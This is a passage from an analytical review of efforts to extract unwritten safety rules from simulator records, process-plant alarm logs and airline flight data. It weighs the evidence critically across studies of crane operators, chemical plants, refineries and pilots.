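Urbančič and Bratko also asked the crane operators to describe their skill, either to teach a novice or as the basis for a control program. Bratko reports in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* that attempts to turn these instructions into working programs never succeeded. But one operator's instruction to change the force "a little before the next minimum" of the trolley's speed suggested that operators watch trends and turning points instead of exact readings. Bratko argues that learning programs should use the same kind of information.

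He tested this on a standard problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Eight students practised on a slowed-down simulator that displayed only four unlabelled bars. Two of those who had succeeded at least once then tried to write down their skill as a computer program. Over about a week they tested many versions of roughly 30 lines each, but none could complete the task. They reported that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably not aware of. They had also relied on how long a value had been moving in one direction, which their programs had no way to use.

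One of the two later gave two 10-second recordings of his own performance to a learning program, which produced several working controllers. The comparison favours the records, but it was unfair because by then he knew that the system was a pole and cart, could see an animation of it, and made the recordings carefully as demonstrations. He also had to adjust the program's settings.

The successful controller didn't reproduce the student's skill, either. It reversed the direction of the force about five times as often as he did, so a rule can do an operator's job well without being the one the operator follows. When Bratko replaced the numbers with signs and directions of change, such as "leaning left" and "rotating right", the program found a simple strategy that looked much more like the student's. But the strategy didn't specify exactly when to reverse the force, so Bratko had to work this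 out through further analysis and experiments.

In the best-known comparison of learned rules with an expert's own, Michalski and Chilausky built two sets of rules in 1980 for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. One set came from an expert's account of how to tell the diseases apart, and a learning program derived the other from 290 diagnosed cases. The learned rules correctly diagnosed 97.6 per cent of 340 further cases, compared with 71.8 per cent for the expert's rules.

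That is a large difference, but diagnosis suits learning programs better than safety does. Every case was labelled with the correct diagnosis, and the training set included examples of every disease. Operator logs have no such labels and record few emergencies. The expert's lower score may also partly reflect the difficulty of expressing judgement as formal rules, rather than a lack of knowledge.

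Experts did better when researchers asked them for something simpler than a full set of rules. In CHURPS, a method Bain and Sammut describe, the expert only estimates how strongly each control affects each goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program uses these estimates to plan a response to every combination of small and large deviations, and C4.5 condenses the plans into rules. On the flight simulator, CHURPS gave smoother and more robust control than cloning, but it required more effort from the expert and much more exact goals for each stage.

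The CHURPS rules also named a substitute to use if the usual control for some quantity failed, even though no recording showed anyone handling such a failure. This knowledge came from the expert's understanding of cause and effect. Cloning was more useful for skills that people could perform but not describe, while asking about causes was more useful for situations that nobody had recorded.

Sharing advice between operators again had mixed results when Urbančič tried it with a physical model crane and diagrams of each volunteer's strategy. Two volunteers improved their times, by 13.5 and 20 per cent, but another did not improve and said he was too used to his own way of working.

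### Staged faults in a formaldehyde plant

Later experiments have used simulators to study how people respond to faults. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked if data that control rooms already record could predict whether an operator would recover from a fault. They recruited 92 people to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, and analysed data from 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25.

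Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so the operator also had to regulate a pump. In the third, a failure in the heat recovery section set off a flood of alarms. The operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the field would supposedly have fixed the cause.

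The researchers divided the participants into four groups with increasing levels of support. The first had paper procedures and no ranking of alarms. The second also had alarm prioritisation, the third had procedures on screen as well, and the fourth added an AI system that detected faults early and suggested what to do. From the logs, a statistical model called a Bayesian network estimated these chances of success:

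| Support | Pressure control fault | Nitrogen supply fault | Heat recovery fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures only | 99% | 69% | 22% |
| Prioritised alarms | 99% | 87% | 52% |
| Plus on-screen procedures | 99% | 86% | 36% |
| Plus AI support | 98% | 91% | 31% |

The AI system made people faster in the first two faults but did not significantly improve the outcome of the third. Judging by the table, it may even have been worse than paper procedures with prioritised alarms. In a second model, a logistic regression, the AI group ranked highest in that fault, at 45 per cent. When each level of support was compared directly with the next, only adding prioritised alarms significantly reduced failures in the third fault, so the order of the other groups is uncertain.

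The Bayesian network predicted success or failure correctly in 89.5 per cent of test cases. Always predicting success would have been correct in about 72 per cent. In an average test, the network identified 18 of 23 failures and wrongly predicted failure between three and four times. The best predictor was the number of alarms that went off, followed by which fault it was. The number of alarms the operator acknowledged, the number of plant displays they opened and their response time improved the predictions slightly.

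These figures overstate how well a control room could forecast trouble. Amazu and colleagues counted alarms over the whole run, and an operator who is failing to control a plant usually sets off more of them, so the count partly measures the failure itself. In the third fault, "response time" was the time of the operator's last action before the temperature spiked, which also depends on the outcome. A live system could use only the alarms so far, and it would have to make its forecast without being given the type of fault.

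The most interesting result for rule mining is that reaction time, or how long the operator took to switch the relevant control from automatic to manual, did not help to predict failure. The researchers' algorithm searched for a cut-off that would separate successful runs from failures and found none. An analyst who mined a rule such as "switch to manual within 60 seconds" from these logs could use this result to reject it, which would be impossible with a field log in which nothing went wrong. But the search combined all three faults, so it could have missed a deadline that matters in only one of them.

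When the researchers added questionnaire answers to the logistic regression, the selected variables included the students' ratings of their workload and of how well they understood the situation, but no longer the number of alarms. Accuracy was about the same, at 84 per cent with the questionnaires and 86 without. The students' own assessments therefore held much of the same information as the logs. It is unclear whether this would be true of experienced operators, who may recognise faults that students have to work out from the procedures.

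### NASA's airline crews

NASA has assembled a much richer set of simulator recordings of professional operators. *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* (Fettrow, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 24 airline pilots flew as 12 crews in a full-motion Boeing 737-800 simulator. The study aimed to record how pilots keep flights safe, which accident investigations mostly leave out. The data are public.

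After a practice run, each crew flew five arrivals into Charlotte, North Carolina, each with two staged problems that the researchers took from reports of real flights. In one arrival, the tailwind was stronger than forecast and the autopilot later failed to make a turn. In another, the aircraft could meet the wake of a plane ahead, which would roll it 20 degrees one way and 40 the other, and a controller then deliberately cleared the crew to the wrong altitude. Most of the problems were everyday ones, and a crew that anticipated them could often avoid them.

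The recordings include the aircraft's movements, the pilots' control inputs, where they looked, their brain and heart activity, and video and sound from the cockpit. The simulator and eye tracker always recorded, but for some pilots much of the eye data was too poor to use. The wristbands, which measured skin response and pulse, often lost their connection.

NASA also used replays to collect the pilots' own accounts of two flights. For one flight, each pilot wrote an incident report from memory, watched a replay and then rewrote the report. Comparing the two versions should show what people leave out when they rely on memory alone. Holbrook (2024), in *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management*, notes that pilots may not report or remember the details of routine success, or may consider them unimportant. For the second flight, the researchers paused the replay after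 every minute and asked the pilots to comment. An analyst could use these comments to check whether a pattern in the flight data was a precaution, a habit or a coincidence.

The published findings are still modest. Stephens, Fettrow and colleagues report in *Psychophysiological Research Methods to Assess Airline Flight Crew Resilient Performance* that crews generally completed every flight without mishap. Three crews rated their own handling of problems significantly lower than four others did, although all the averages were above the middle of the scale. One of the three also had the largest pupils and the slowest eye movements. The researchers suggest that these measures might help identify crews that cope less well, but the other two low-scoring crews did not show this pattern. They also point out that nobody had validated the rating scale and that they averaged the eye data over whole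 flights, including uneventful parts.

Nobody has yet published safety rules mined from these recordings. According to Aviation Week, a team from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and NASA is coding them for signs that crews anticipated problems, made plans and coordinated their responses. The crews nearly always succeeded, so the dataset, like many field records, has few failures to compare with the successes.

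### What simulators add and what they distort

Simulator records are easier to interpret than field logs in several ways because researchers stage the faults. They know what went wrong and when, so they can measure a delay from the fault itself instead of from the first alarm. All participants face the same problem, which makes it easier to separate one person's habits from what the situation requires. Participants can also fail without hurting anyone, and the formaldehyde experiment produced enough failures to compare with the successes.

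But people in an experiment expect something to happen. A student who knows that a fault is coming within minutes will probably watch the screens more closely than an operator in the seventh hour of a quiet night shift. Shutting down a simulated plant loses no production, so a rule about when to shut down could be more cautious than real practice. NASA tried to make its experiment more realistic with a live air traffic controller, realistic flight paperwork and the pilots' own company tablets, but the pilots also wore scalp electrodes, which they would not wear on a normal flight.

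A simulator can also misrepresent the machine. Bain and Sammut disabled the rudder in their flight simulator on advice that the program modelled it incorrectly, so no clone trained there could learn to use one. An unnoticed error is more dangerous. If a tank simulator didn't model how the liquid decomposes above 90 °C, operators could heat it to 95 °C without consequence, and an algorithm could learn from their runs that 95 °C is safe.

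## Field records from process plants

A working plant's log has none of these distortions, because the faults are real and the operators don't know when one is coming. But nobody notes what went wrong, so an analyst has to work out from the log which actions responded to which alarms. Engineers usually do this with process mining, a group of techniques that use time-stamped records to reconstruct how people carry out a task. Process mining is widespread in business, where each record usually belongs to a known case, such as one customer's order. A plant log just lists events one after another, even though several problems may be going on at once.

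### From a log to a workflow

In *Process Discovery of Operator Actions in Response to Alarms in Industrial Facilities*, Li (2018) began by cleaning a year of records from an industrial pipeline. Some time stamps were wrong around noon and midnight, and others had missing digits or stray symbols. Li then paired each alarm with its return to normal and looked for operator actions in between. At first he kept only actions on the same instrument as the alarm. This left 6,805 of the 13,917 events and produced only four or five useful relationships, because operators often respond to an alarm on one piece of equipment by adjusting another.

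A different method avoids the pairing by treating the whole log as one long sequence. Hu, Al-Dabbagh and colleagues, in *Extraction and Graphical Representation of Operator Responses to Multivariate Alarms* (2018), with Li as a co-author, counted how often each event came directly after each other event. If |A > B| is the number of times that B comes immediately after A, the dependency score is

A → B = (|A > B| − |B > A|) / (|A > B| + |B > A| + 1).

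Suppose that in the tank's log, the valve opens immediately after the alarm 48 times and the reverse happens once. The score is (48 − 1) / (48 + 1 + 1) = 47/50, or 0.94. A score close to 1 means the two events nearly always come in that order. The extra 1 in the denominator lowers the score for rare pairs. If B follows A four times and the reverse never happens, the score is 0.8, and it takes nine such cases to reach 0.9.

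The program calculates similar scores for events that follow each other within a set window, and for loops in which A leads to B and back to A. It discards every pair that scores below a chosen threshold and draws the rest as arrows in a diagram called a workflow.

Hu and colleagues analyzed a log of 13,917 events of 134 types and set the threshold at 0.9. The program found the dependencies, and the researchers drew the workflows by hand. In one workflow, closing a valve set off a low alarm and two pumps stopped. An operator then reopened the valve, and the alarm cleared. In another, three high alarms on one variable sounded in order of severity and cleared in reverse order without operator action.

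The score does not measure how often operators respond to an alarm. If the tank's alarm had sounded 1,000 times and the valve had opened next only 48 times, the score would still be 0.94, even though the rule "when the alarm sounds, open the valve" would hold for fewer than 5 per cent of the alarms. Hu and colleagues define a direct dependency as one event causing another, but the counts show only the order in which the events occurred.

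An unrelated entry between the alarm and the response also stops them from counting as a pair. The window-based score allows for such entries, but it finds so many links that Li left them out to keep his workflows manageable. He also ignored any event that occurred fewer than ten times in the year, which removed 14 of the 134 types. A response that operators use only in a rare upset would be among the first removed.

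### Alarms cleared by changing the limit

In one of Hu and colleagues' workflows, a variable had three alarms, for low, "low low" and "very low" readings. Operators usually sent a command to open a valve, and the low alarm cleared once the valve opened. Meanwhile, an operator changed the alarm limits, which cleared the two more serious alarms.

Adjusting an alarm limit could be good practice. The plant may have been running in a way that made low readings normal, or the instrument may have been faulty. Many alarms are also of little use. Li cites industry guidance that operators should face an average of no more than about six alarms an hour, while petrochemical plants averaged 54, with peaks above 1,000. An operator who adjusts a badly chosen limit makes the alarms that matter easier to notice.

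It could equally be a workaround by someone who wanted the alarms to stop before the problem was solved. Raising an alarm limit is dangerous because alarms are meant to give operators time to act. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that runs chemical processes and sets its alarms to sound before the plant reaches the limits that trigger automatic protection. Raising the tank's alarm limit from 7 metres to 7.5 would halve the warning before an overflow, from 120 seconds to 60 with ordinary inflow and from 40 seconds to 20 in the upset.

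The log entry is the same in either case, because it doesn't give the operator's reason or show whether a supervisor agreed. An analyst could narrow the possibilities by checking other records to see whether the plant had just switched operating modes, whether the operator later restored the limit and whether the alarm came back. In an example in Li's thesis, three high alarms sounded within three minutes. About 36 minutes later an operator changed the limit and all three cleared in the same second. The first alarm returned after another 28 minutes, and a further limit change cleared it. The operator seems to have been moving the limit to keep up with the reading, but may have had a good reason, such as a repair already under way.

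The identical time stamps for actions and cleared alarms may be useful, although Li treats them as imprecise data because an alarm should clear after an action. A level or pressure takes time to recover after a valve opens, while a new alarm limit can clear the alarm at once. A program could probably use this difference to separate actions that changed the process from actions that changed only the alarm.

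The difference matters when choosing the best response. Li proposed comparing responses by how quickly they clear the alarm, how many steps they take, how often operators use them, and the alarm's priority. Changing the alarm limit takes one step and clears the alarm immediately, so it would do well on the first two measures even if the process stayed just as dangerous. In one of the sequences Li lists as "correct operating procedures", the operator first changes the limit, then opens a valve and starts two pumps. Li left expert review of the results to future work, as did Hu and colleagues.

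### Comparing the log with procedures and staff

A smaller study shows how much such a check can change the interpretation. In *Monitoring Safety of Process Operations Using Industrial Workflows* (2015), Dasani, Shah and colleagues examined one start-up of a gas-fired boiler at the University of Alberta's heating plant. The control system recorded 735 alarms and events in three hours. Under the written procedure, operators should light burners 1, 2 and 3 in rotation for 20 minutes each, to warm the boiler evenly and avoid damaging its thick metal parts. According to the log, the crew lit burner 1, then burner 4, then burner 3, and finished with burners 2 and 3 alight.

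According to the shift supervisor's log, the boiler was starting from hot standby, which explains most of what looked like a clear violation of the procedure. In that condition, operators can light any two of the bottom burners without rotating them. The crew was following this unwritten exception, and the researchers recommended adding it to the procedure.

The supervisor's log also showed that nobody had lit burner 4. Its oversensitive flame detector had picked up the flame of burner 1, directly below. Burner 4 appeared even in the workflow that was supposed to show only the operators' commands. The system had also recorded burner 1 under burner 5's tag. The researchers confirmed their findings with the crew who had started the boiler. Without that check, an algorithm could have wrongly learned to light burner 4 second.

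In *Identifying procedural automation opportunities in the process industry*, van der Hoorn (2023) looked for operator responses to alarms that were regular enough to automate at Shell's Rotterdam site. The log covered two units for more than three years and contained 2,266 different alarms and 28,646 different operator actions. For each alarm, his program first selected equipment on the same plant drawing or a directly connected one. For a fan vibration alarm, this narrowed the search from 13,139 tags to 383. A statistical test then identified the tags that operators used unusually often after the alarm, and a pattern-mining program looked for sequences that appeared in at least 8 per cent of the episodes.

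Van der Hoorn learned the correct responses to 20 alarms from plant documents and discussions with staff. He used ten of the alarms to tune the program and ten to test it. For eight of the test alarms, the most common sequence the program mined was the known response, and for another it was the known response with an extra action. For the remaining alarm, the most common response was to mute it.

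The test shows that the program can find documented responses in a noisy log. But in the eight successful cases, operators followed the exact sequence in only 11 to 30 per cent of episodes, so even the most common response was far from universal. Some of the other episodes were small variations, such as skipping a step because the equipment was already in manual mode.

The disagreements with the documents are more useful for finding unwritten rules. The documented response to the fan vibration alarm is to slow the fan if possible, but in the log, operators also often sped it up. Staff confirmed that speeding it up was valid, because the fan resonates at a particular speed and operators can move away from that speed in either direction. The underlying rule is to avoid a narrow range of speeds. Neither the documented response nor the most common pattern expresses this rule, and the two opposite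 actions made sense only after staff explained them.

The documents name three controllers to adjust in response to a pressure alarm on a compressor. The log shows that operators rarely used them and instead increased the flow through the compressor with a different control. Staff thought this alarm was a good candidate for automation, but van der Hoorn concluded that someone first had to examine when operators choose each action. The log can't show which method is safer.

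The predictability of a response was also a poor guide to whether staff considered it worth automating. Van der Hoorn ranked the 400 most frequent alarms by how predictable the response was, how often the alarm occurred and its priority, then discussed the top ten with staff. They thought only two were good candidates. Three involved equipment around distillation columns, which they considered too complex for a fixed sequence of actions, and two had consequences too minor to justify the effort. The other three were already part of automated procedures. One of those was a high-level alarm that sounded because operators deliberately overfilled a vessel with oil needed for a later procedure, so an algorithm that treated every alarm as a sign of trouble would have misclassified it.

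### How the analyst's choices affect the patterns

János Abonyi and his colleagues at the University of Pannonia in Hungary have mined oil refinery logs, and their work shows how many decisions an analyst makes before any pattern appears. In *Towards Operator 4.0, Increasing Production Efficiency and Reducing Operator Workload*, Dörgő, Varga and colleagues (2018) analysed about four months of records from a delayed coker, a unit that breaks down heavy oil, at MOL's Danube Refinery. The log had more than 2,000 tags.

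The researchers assumed that actions within ten seconds of each other were part of one response, because earlier work had suggested that process operators take about 20 seconds to react. Process engineers helped them set two longer windows for linking actions to the alarms that came before and after. This produced more than 5,000 stretches of activity containing almost 10,000 series of actions. A window that is too short would split a slow, careful response in two, and one that is too long could combine responses to unrelated problems.

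They also ignored the order of actions within a series when looking for common combinations, because operators may do the same things in a different order. This avoids mistaking one person's habitual order for a rule, but it hides cases where the order matters for safety. One pair of actions appeared together in about 9 per cent of the series. Looking more closely at this pair, the team found nine timed connections between actions but only two between actions and alarms. Some of the repeated actions were an operator pressing a button several times to change a setting step by step. The paper reports no check of the patterns by plant staff.

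Bántay (2025), in *Frequent pattern and process mining-based process operation analysis*, studied a plant that makes a petrol component using hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic. The study first appeared in *Simultaneous Process Mining of Process Events and Operator Actions for Alarm Management* (Bántay, Dörgö and colleagues, 2022). The plant had more than 400 tags and recorded over 200,000 events in four months. Bántay kept only alarms, returns to normal and operator actions, which left about 80,000 events. He also discarded alarms that lasted less than five seconds or more than eight hours.

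The remaining data gave some sensible results. When the liquid level at the bottom of one column set off an alarm, operators often adjusted the flow into the bottom of the column or the steam that heats it. Two alarms related to the same pump almost always sounded together, so Bántay suggested that experts review whether the plant needed both.

However, the filter removed some of the most interesting evidence of unwritten safety rules, including alarms that operators had acknowledged, suppressed or shelved (silenced for a time). Those entries could show which alarms operators no longer trusted, and which ones they silenced without taking any other action. An alarm that lasts more than eight hours may be useless, or it may show a fault that everyone has come to tolerate. Removing such entries makes the workflow easier to read, but it also makes the operators' work look closer to the written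 procedure.

### What never reaches the log

Hu and colleagues separate the actions that a control system normally records, such as moving a valve or changing a limit, from those it normally does not. Unrecorded actions include talking to other workers, scheduling tasks, checking manuals or notes, and thinking about causes and solutions. Li considers expert knowledge the only way to recover these unrecorded actions.

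When a log omits some of an operator's actions, a rule mined from it can lack the safety step. For example, a tank operator might always phone the unit downstream before opening the valve, because a sudden flow could flood its equipment. The log would show only an alarm, a gap of 50 seconds and an open valve. An analyst might conclude that the operator was slow, and a program trained to respond faster would leave no time for the call.

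Field rounds cause a similar problem. If a colleague at the tank finds the level gauge stuck and reports this by radio, changing the alarm limit may be a reasonable temporary measure, but in the log it would look the same as silencing a genuine warning.

Some systems also record what information operators request. Dasani and colleagues note that a log can include requests to view process trends or diagnostic information, and Amazu and colleagues counted how many displays each student opened in their simulated formaldehyde plant. Such entries could show that an operator checked the downstream pressure before acting, but not what the operator concluded from it.

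### Advice systems and adoption by plants

Hu and colleagues hope that mined workflows will help operators decide what to do during an alarm, as does Li. But a system trained to predict what operators usually do would recommend muting the alarm in Rotterdam, and would score well for accuracy. To give good advice, it would also need data on how each episode ended and whether the action improved the state of the plant or only the alarm display.

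Recent research on advice systems has turned to large language models, often combined with other sources of information. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant that converts sensor readings into text and passes them to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The assistant correctly flagged impossible readings such as negative flow rates. The agents in *OperAItor* receive alarms triggered by preset thresholds and must choose a response that suits the underlying process condition, since acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the plant. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) examines whether a language model that reasons at length before answering can handle abnormal situations, which control-room operators still manage themselves. Stopping the plant is not an easy solution, because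 it loses production and requires both a shutdown and a start-up.

An assistant that works from sensor readings and documents will not learn to mute an alarm just because operators do. But it will miss unwritten remedies, such as speeding up a vibrating fan. Plant history could supply these remedies, and engineers could review them before an assistant uses them.

None of these plant studies documents a plant adopting a mined rule in its written procedures or alarm settings. Dasani and colleagues reported the wrong burner tag to the plant and recommended a change to the start-up procedure, but do not say whether the plant made the change. Van der Hoorn's two candidates for automation needed further investigation. Bántay comes closest, because he applied his method in a project to improve the plant's alarms. He writes in his dissertation that the operators' workload has decreased, but in his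 separate summary he writes only that it can be decreased. Neither document gives figures or names an alarm setting that the plant changed.

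## Field records from airline flights

Flight recordings are easier to search than a plant's log because every flight goes through the same stages and the recorder samples the same quantities throughout. Airlines routinely check these recordings, but mainly to find flights in which something went wrong. An analyst looking for unwritten safety rules also needs to know what crews did when an incident was becoming likely but did not occur.

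### How flight data monitoring works

When a flight exceeds a preset limit, the monitoring program raises an alert, which airlines call an exceedance. In the United States this monitoring is voluntary. According to the FAA's guidance, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), airlines share combined data with the regulator, without identifying details, so that it can follow national trends.

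One common alert concerns speed during the approach to landing. An aircraft that is still too fast near the ground may land hard or run off the end of the runway. Janakiraman (2017), in *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning*, gives the rule as

airspeed at 1,000 feet > target speed + tolerance.

The alert identifies a fast approach but not the reason for it, so analysts must work out the causes by hand. Janakiraman mentions an airline with 280 aircraft that operated about 1,000 flights a day and flagged about 900 incidents, excluding the mildest.

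Alerts also miss the actions that prevent these events. Baron and Peterson give an example in *Flight Safety Data Storytelling* involving flaps, the surfaces that crews extend from the wings to fly slowly. Each flap setting has a maximum speed. Airbus crews learn to select the first setting, slow down, select the second and then lower the landing gear. Suppose a heavy aircraft is descending with a tailwind, which makes it come down faster than usual and gain speed. One crew follows this sequence, the aircraft exceeds the limit for the second setting, and the monitoring program raises an alert. Another crew in the same conditions lowers the landing gear first. The extra drag slows the aircraft, so the crew can select the second setting safely.

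The second crew's recording contains a useful unwritten rule, but without an alert nobody has a reason to look at it. A stricter limit would find more flights that came close to going too fast but still miss the crews that acted early. Baron and Peterson's example is hypothetical, and they do not estimate how often crews change the sequence in this way.

### The case for studying what goes right

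The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the usual approach to safety Safety-I. It defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, so analysts look for the causes of accidents and try to remove them. Hollnagel proposes an alternative, Safety-II, which defines safety as having as many things as possible go right. In this view, people keep a system safe by constantly adjusting to conditions that no procedure fully describes, so analysts should study those adjustments in everyday work.

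A NASA team led by Jon Holbrook applied this idea to airlines. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues point out that fatal accidents are too rare to provide much evidence. At a rate of one in 10 million flights, accident statistics could take up to six years to show whether a change had made flying safer. An industry working group found that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of flights, usually without difficulty. Holbrook argued in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions* (2021) that an analyst who studies only failures has an unrepresentative sample of what pilots do.

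Supporters of Safety-II often quote an estimate by NASA's Immanuel Barshi that pilots contribute positively to safety about 157,000 times for every time human error contributes to an accident (Stephens and Oza, 2025, *Gap Analysis for the Development of an IASMS for Commercial Aviation Operations*). He later raised the figure to 628,000. An estimate that can quadruple depends heavily on what counts as a contribution, and neither figure is a count of accidents that pilots prevented.

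Some of the main objections to Safety-II come from researchers who use it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that a good outcome doesn't prove that the crew acted well, because crews can take risks and still complete a flight, especially in a system with so many other protections. They also give the example of abandoning a take-off, which is safer in some circumstances and more dangerous in others. Another objection is that skilled adaptation can hide a bad design. Stewart and Matthews, in *Resilient Strategies in Commercial Aviation*, argue that if people feel compelled to alter a procedure, the procedure probably needs to change.

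The story that Holbrook and colleagues use to introduce their argument is also equally a warning against learning only from flights that went well. During the Second World War, analysts mapped the bullet holes on returning aircraft and planned to put armour where the holes were most common. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit in the other places had not come back. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that safety analysts should look for the successes missing from their data, but Wald's data consisted entirely of successes, and the missing aircraft were the ones that had crashed. They do recommend learning from both successes and failures.

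### What pilots and controllers described

The 2019 assessment began with interviews of 21 airline pilots at a US airport during breaks between flights. The team asked each pilot to describe an unplanned or unexpected event from routine work, then asked follow-up questions about four abilities that Hollnagel associates with coping well: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. The format resembles the critical decision method, but it starts from ordinary disturbances instead of unusual incidents.

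The team also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers who had worked in airport towers and averaged 33 years' experience. Each controller gave an individual interview of about 45 minutes, completed a questionnaire and joined a group discussion.

The researchers drew up 17 candidate strategies from these accounts. Participants described listening to other aircraft on the shared radio frequency, predicting when they would need to "buy time", and noticing when a crew sounded inexperienced or stressed. Pilots whose aircraft had struck a bird reported it over the radio, which helped the aircraft behind them but only added to their own work.

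The controllers' answers suggest that much of this is outside the written rules. Nine of the 12 said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that policies or procedures didn't explicitly cover, and seven of those nine said they did so at least once a day. All 12 had filed incident reports, but none of those reports had focused on what went well. They considered adapting to routine disturbances part of the job.

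These are self-reports, and the controllers had heard a presentation on the four abilities before their interviews, which may have influenced what they described. Nobody tested whether the strategies made flights safer. The strategies are too general to be safety specifications. "Anticipate resource gaps", for example, could refer to a shortage of fuel, time or space. To look for it in flight data, the team had to choose a particular action that would show up in a recording.

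### Flights that nearly went too fast

The team chose actions that prevented the high-speed alert at 1,000 feet. It used Janakiraman's program, which looks for precursors, meaning events that tend to come before an alert in the same flight. The training and test data were recordings of 500 flights with the alert and 500 without. Each recording had about 300 variables, and the researchers kept 60. They labelled each flight only by whether it had an alert, so nobody had to mark the moment when a flight began to go wrong.

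In the version Janakiraman describes, the program takes readings every quarter of a nautical mile from about 25 miles out, which gives roughly 100 points per flight. At each point, a neural network uses the data so far to produce a score between 0 and 1. The score for the whole flight is the highest of these:

flight score = max(p₁, p₂, …, p₁₀₀).

Training pushes the flight score towards 1 if there was an alert and towards 0 if there wasn't. Every point in a flight without an alert therefore has to score low, while a flight with an alert needs only one high point. A rise in the score marks a possible precursor, and a later fall marks a possible correction.

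Holbrook and colleagues searched the flights without an alert for scores that rose and then fell, and they illustrate two cases. In one, the selected speed was higher than usual for that stage of the approach. After the crew lowered it, the nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed and the score dropped sharply. In the other, the aircraft was descending much faster than normal and gaining speed. The pilot reduced the rate of descent, and the speed steadied. It was still higher than on 90 per cent of the flights without an alert, but within the limit.

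These examples show that flight data can contain corrections that ordinary alerts miss. They don't show that either flight would have gone too fast without the correction, or that the crew acted to prevent this. A controller might have asked for a different speed, for instance. Holbrook and colleagues do not report how many flights recovered, so the two examples could be typical or exceptional.

A high score on a flight without an alert can also be the program's mistake. The program classifies a flight as one with an alert if the score passes 0.5 at any point, so a flight that passes 0.5 and then recovers without an alert counts as a false positive. Janakiraman examined two false positives. In one, somebody corrected a high speed setting, which looked like a real recovery. In the other, the flaps were late but the speed stayed normal throughout, so there was nothing to recover from. An analyst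 has to inspect each false positive to tell whether the flight recovered or the program was wrong.

The program predicted alerts very well, scoring 0.98 on flights held back from training for area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy. Given one flight with an alert and one without, it would give the first a higher score about 98 per cent of the time. But the labels came from the speed rule, so this result validates the program only against that rule. Three experts commented on the precursors, but Janakiraman reports no measured test of whether the precursors were genuine, and writes that the models still need expert feedback.

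The analysis suggested a rule that a computer could check. About 85 per cent of flights without an alert had their final flaps set one nautical mile before the 1,000-foot point, compared with 12 per cent of flights with an alert. A mined rule might therefore require crews to set final flaps by then. But high speed could cause late flaps rather than result from them, since crews have to slow down before extending flaps. Janakiraman suggests that this may have happened on one of the flights.

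Used as a warning, the rule would also raise many false alarms. The study compared equal numbers of flights with and without the alert. If only 1 flight in 100 normally has an alert, and the study's percentages still hold, only about 1 in 18 flights with late flaps would go on to have one.

Baron and Peterson propose a more informative comparison. After an alert, their program would look for other flights that began in the same conditions but had no alert, and compare what the crews did. In the flap example, it would compare the crew that lowered the landing gear early with the crew that didn't. This would provide the bad traces that most operator records lack, and make it easier to tell a useful action from a habit. The proposal is still a concept, and it would work only if the data included the conditions that mattered.

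### Where crews check their controls

For the second search, NASA's team chose "manage priorities", which includes fitting tasks into the time available. Before take-off, pilots have to move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range to make sure they work. Skipping this check can be fatal, as it was in the 2014 crash of a Gulfstream jet at Bedford, Massachusetts. The crew can choose when to do the check on the way to the runway, so the team expected to see a pattern if pilots were timing it strategically.

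The researchers found the checks in recordings of 980 departures from Barcelona by looking for full movements of all three controls. In 478 departures, or 48.8 per cent, the crew made the check at the same right-angled turn, where aircraft join the taxiway parallel to the runway. In about two-thirds of departures, the crew made it either at that turn or at one of four others. No crew made the check before starting to taxi.

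Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the main turn is convenient because only one route remains and the pilots can probably see the runway and the queue. They would then have attention to spare and could estimate how soon they would take off. This may well be an unwritten rule for managing workload, but the same pattern could come from an airline's training or from pilots copying one another. The airport's layout also matters, because aircraft heading for the same runway pass through the same turns.

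The result is good evidence that the practice is common, but the team did not test whether the practice is safer. Testing that would require comparing the places where crews made the check, for example by how often they were interrupted or rushed. There is also no sign that the other half of the crews did anything wrong. Some may have been waiting in a long queue, and others may have had a fast taxi and needed to finish early. Repeating the analysis at an airport with a different layout could help show whether the practice is a general strategy or a local habit.

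### Finding out why

Holbrook and colleagues concluded that flight data can establish what happened, when and where, but that researchers need people's accounts to learn why. They suggested interviewing pilots who fly from Barcelona about the timing of their checks. Such interviews could explain a common practice, but to explain one unusual flight, researchers would have to find its crew or a report the crew wrote.

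Privacy protections make it difficult to match a recording with weather, air traffic or the crew's report. Much of the airlines' data loses the airline's name and the time of the flight before it enters the national sharing system. This protects pilots and companies from punishment or legal action, but it also removes details that analysts need for matching. Stephens and Oza describe similar barriers within individual airlines, where analysts often lack permission to connect different sources and the files sometimes have no shared flight number, date and time to connect them by.

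Airlines and crews participate voluntarily, so removing the protections could leave researchers without the data. In the United States, the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) gives legal protection to the information the agency receives. It might be safer for a trusted team inside each airline to link the records and contact crews before anyone removes the identifying details.

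Analysts can also match some records by place instead of by flight. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 per cent stayed within 300 feet of the published altitudes and one mile of the published arrival route. Many of the deviations probably have ordinary explanations, such as avoiding storms, so the figure does not measure how often crews follow unwritten safety rules.

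Stewart and Matthews looked more closely at one arrival into Dallas Fort Worth. The published route required aircraft to cross a point called DELMO at 11,000 feet, but radar tracks showed aircraft crossing at 10,000 and 12,000 feet. They then searched voluntary safety reports for the names of the arrival and DELMO. In one report, a crew approaching DELMO received an automatic instruction to climb because of a conflict with another aircraft. The published altitude later changed to 12,000 feet.

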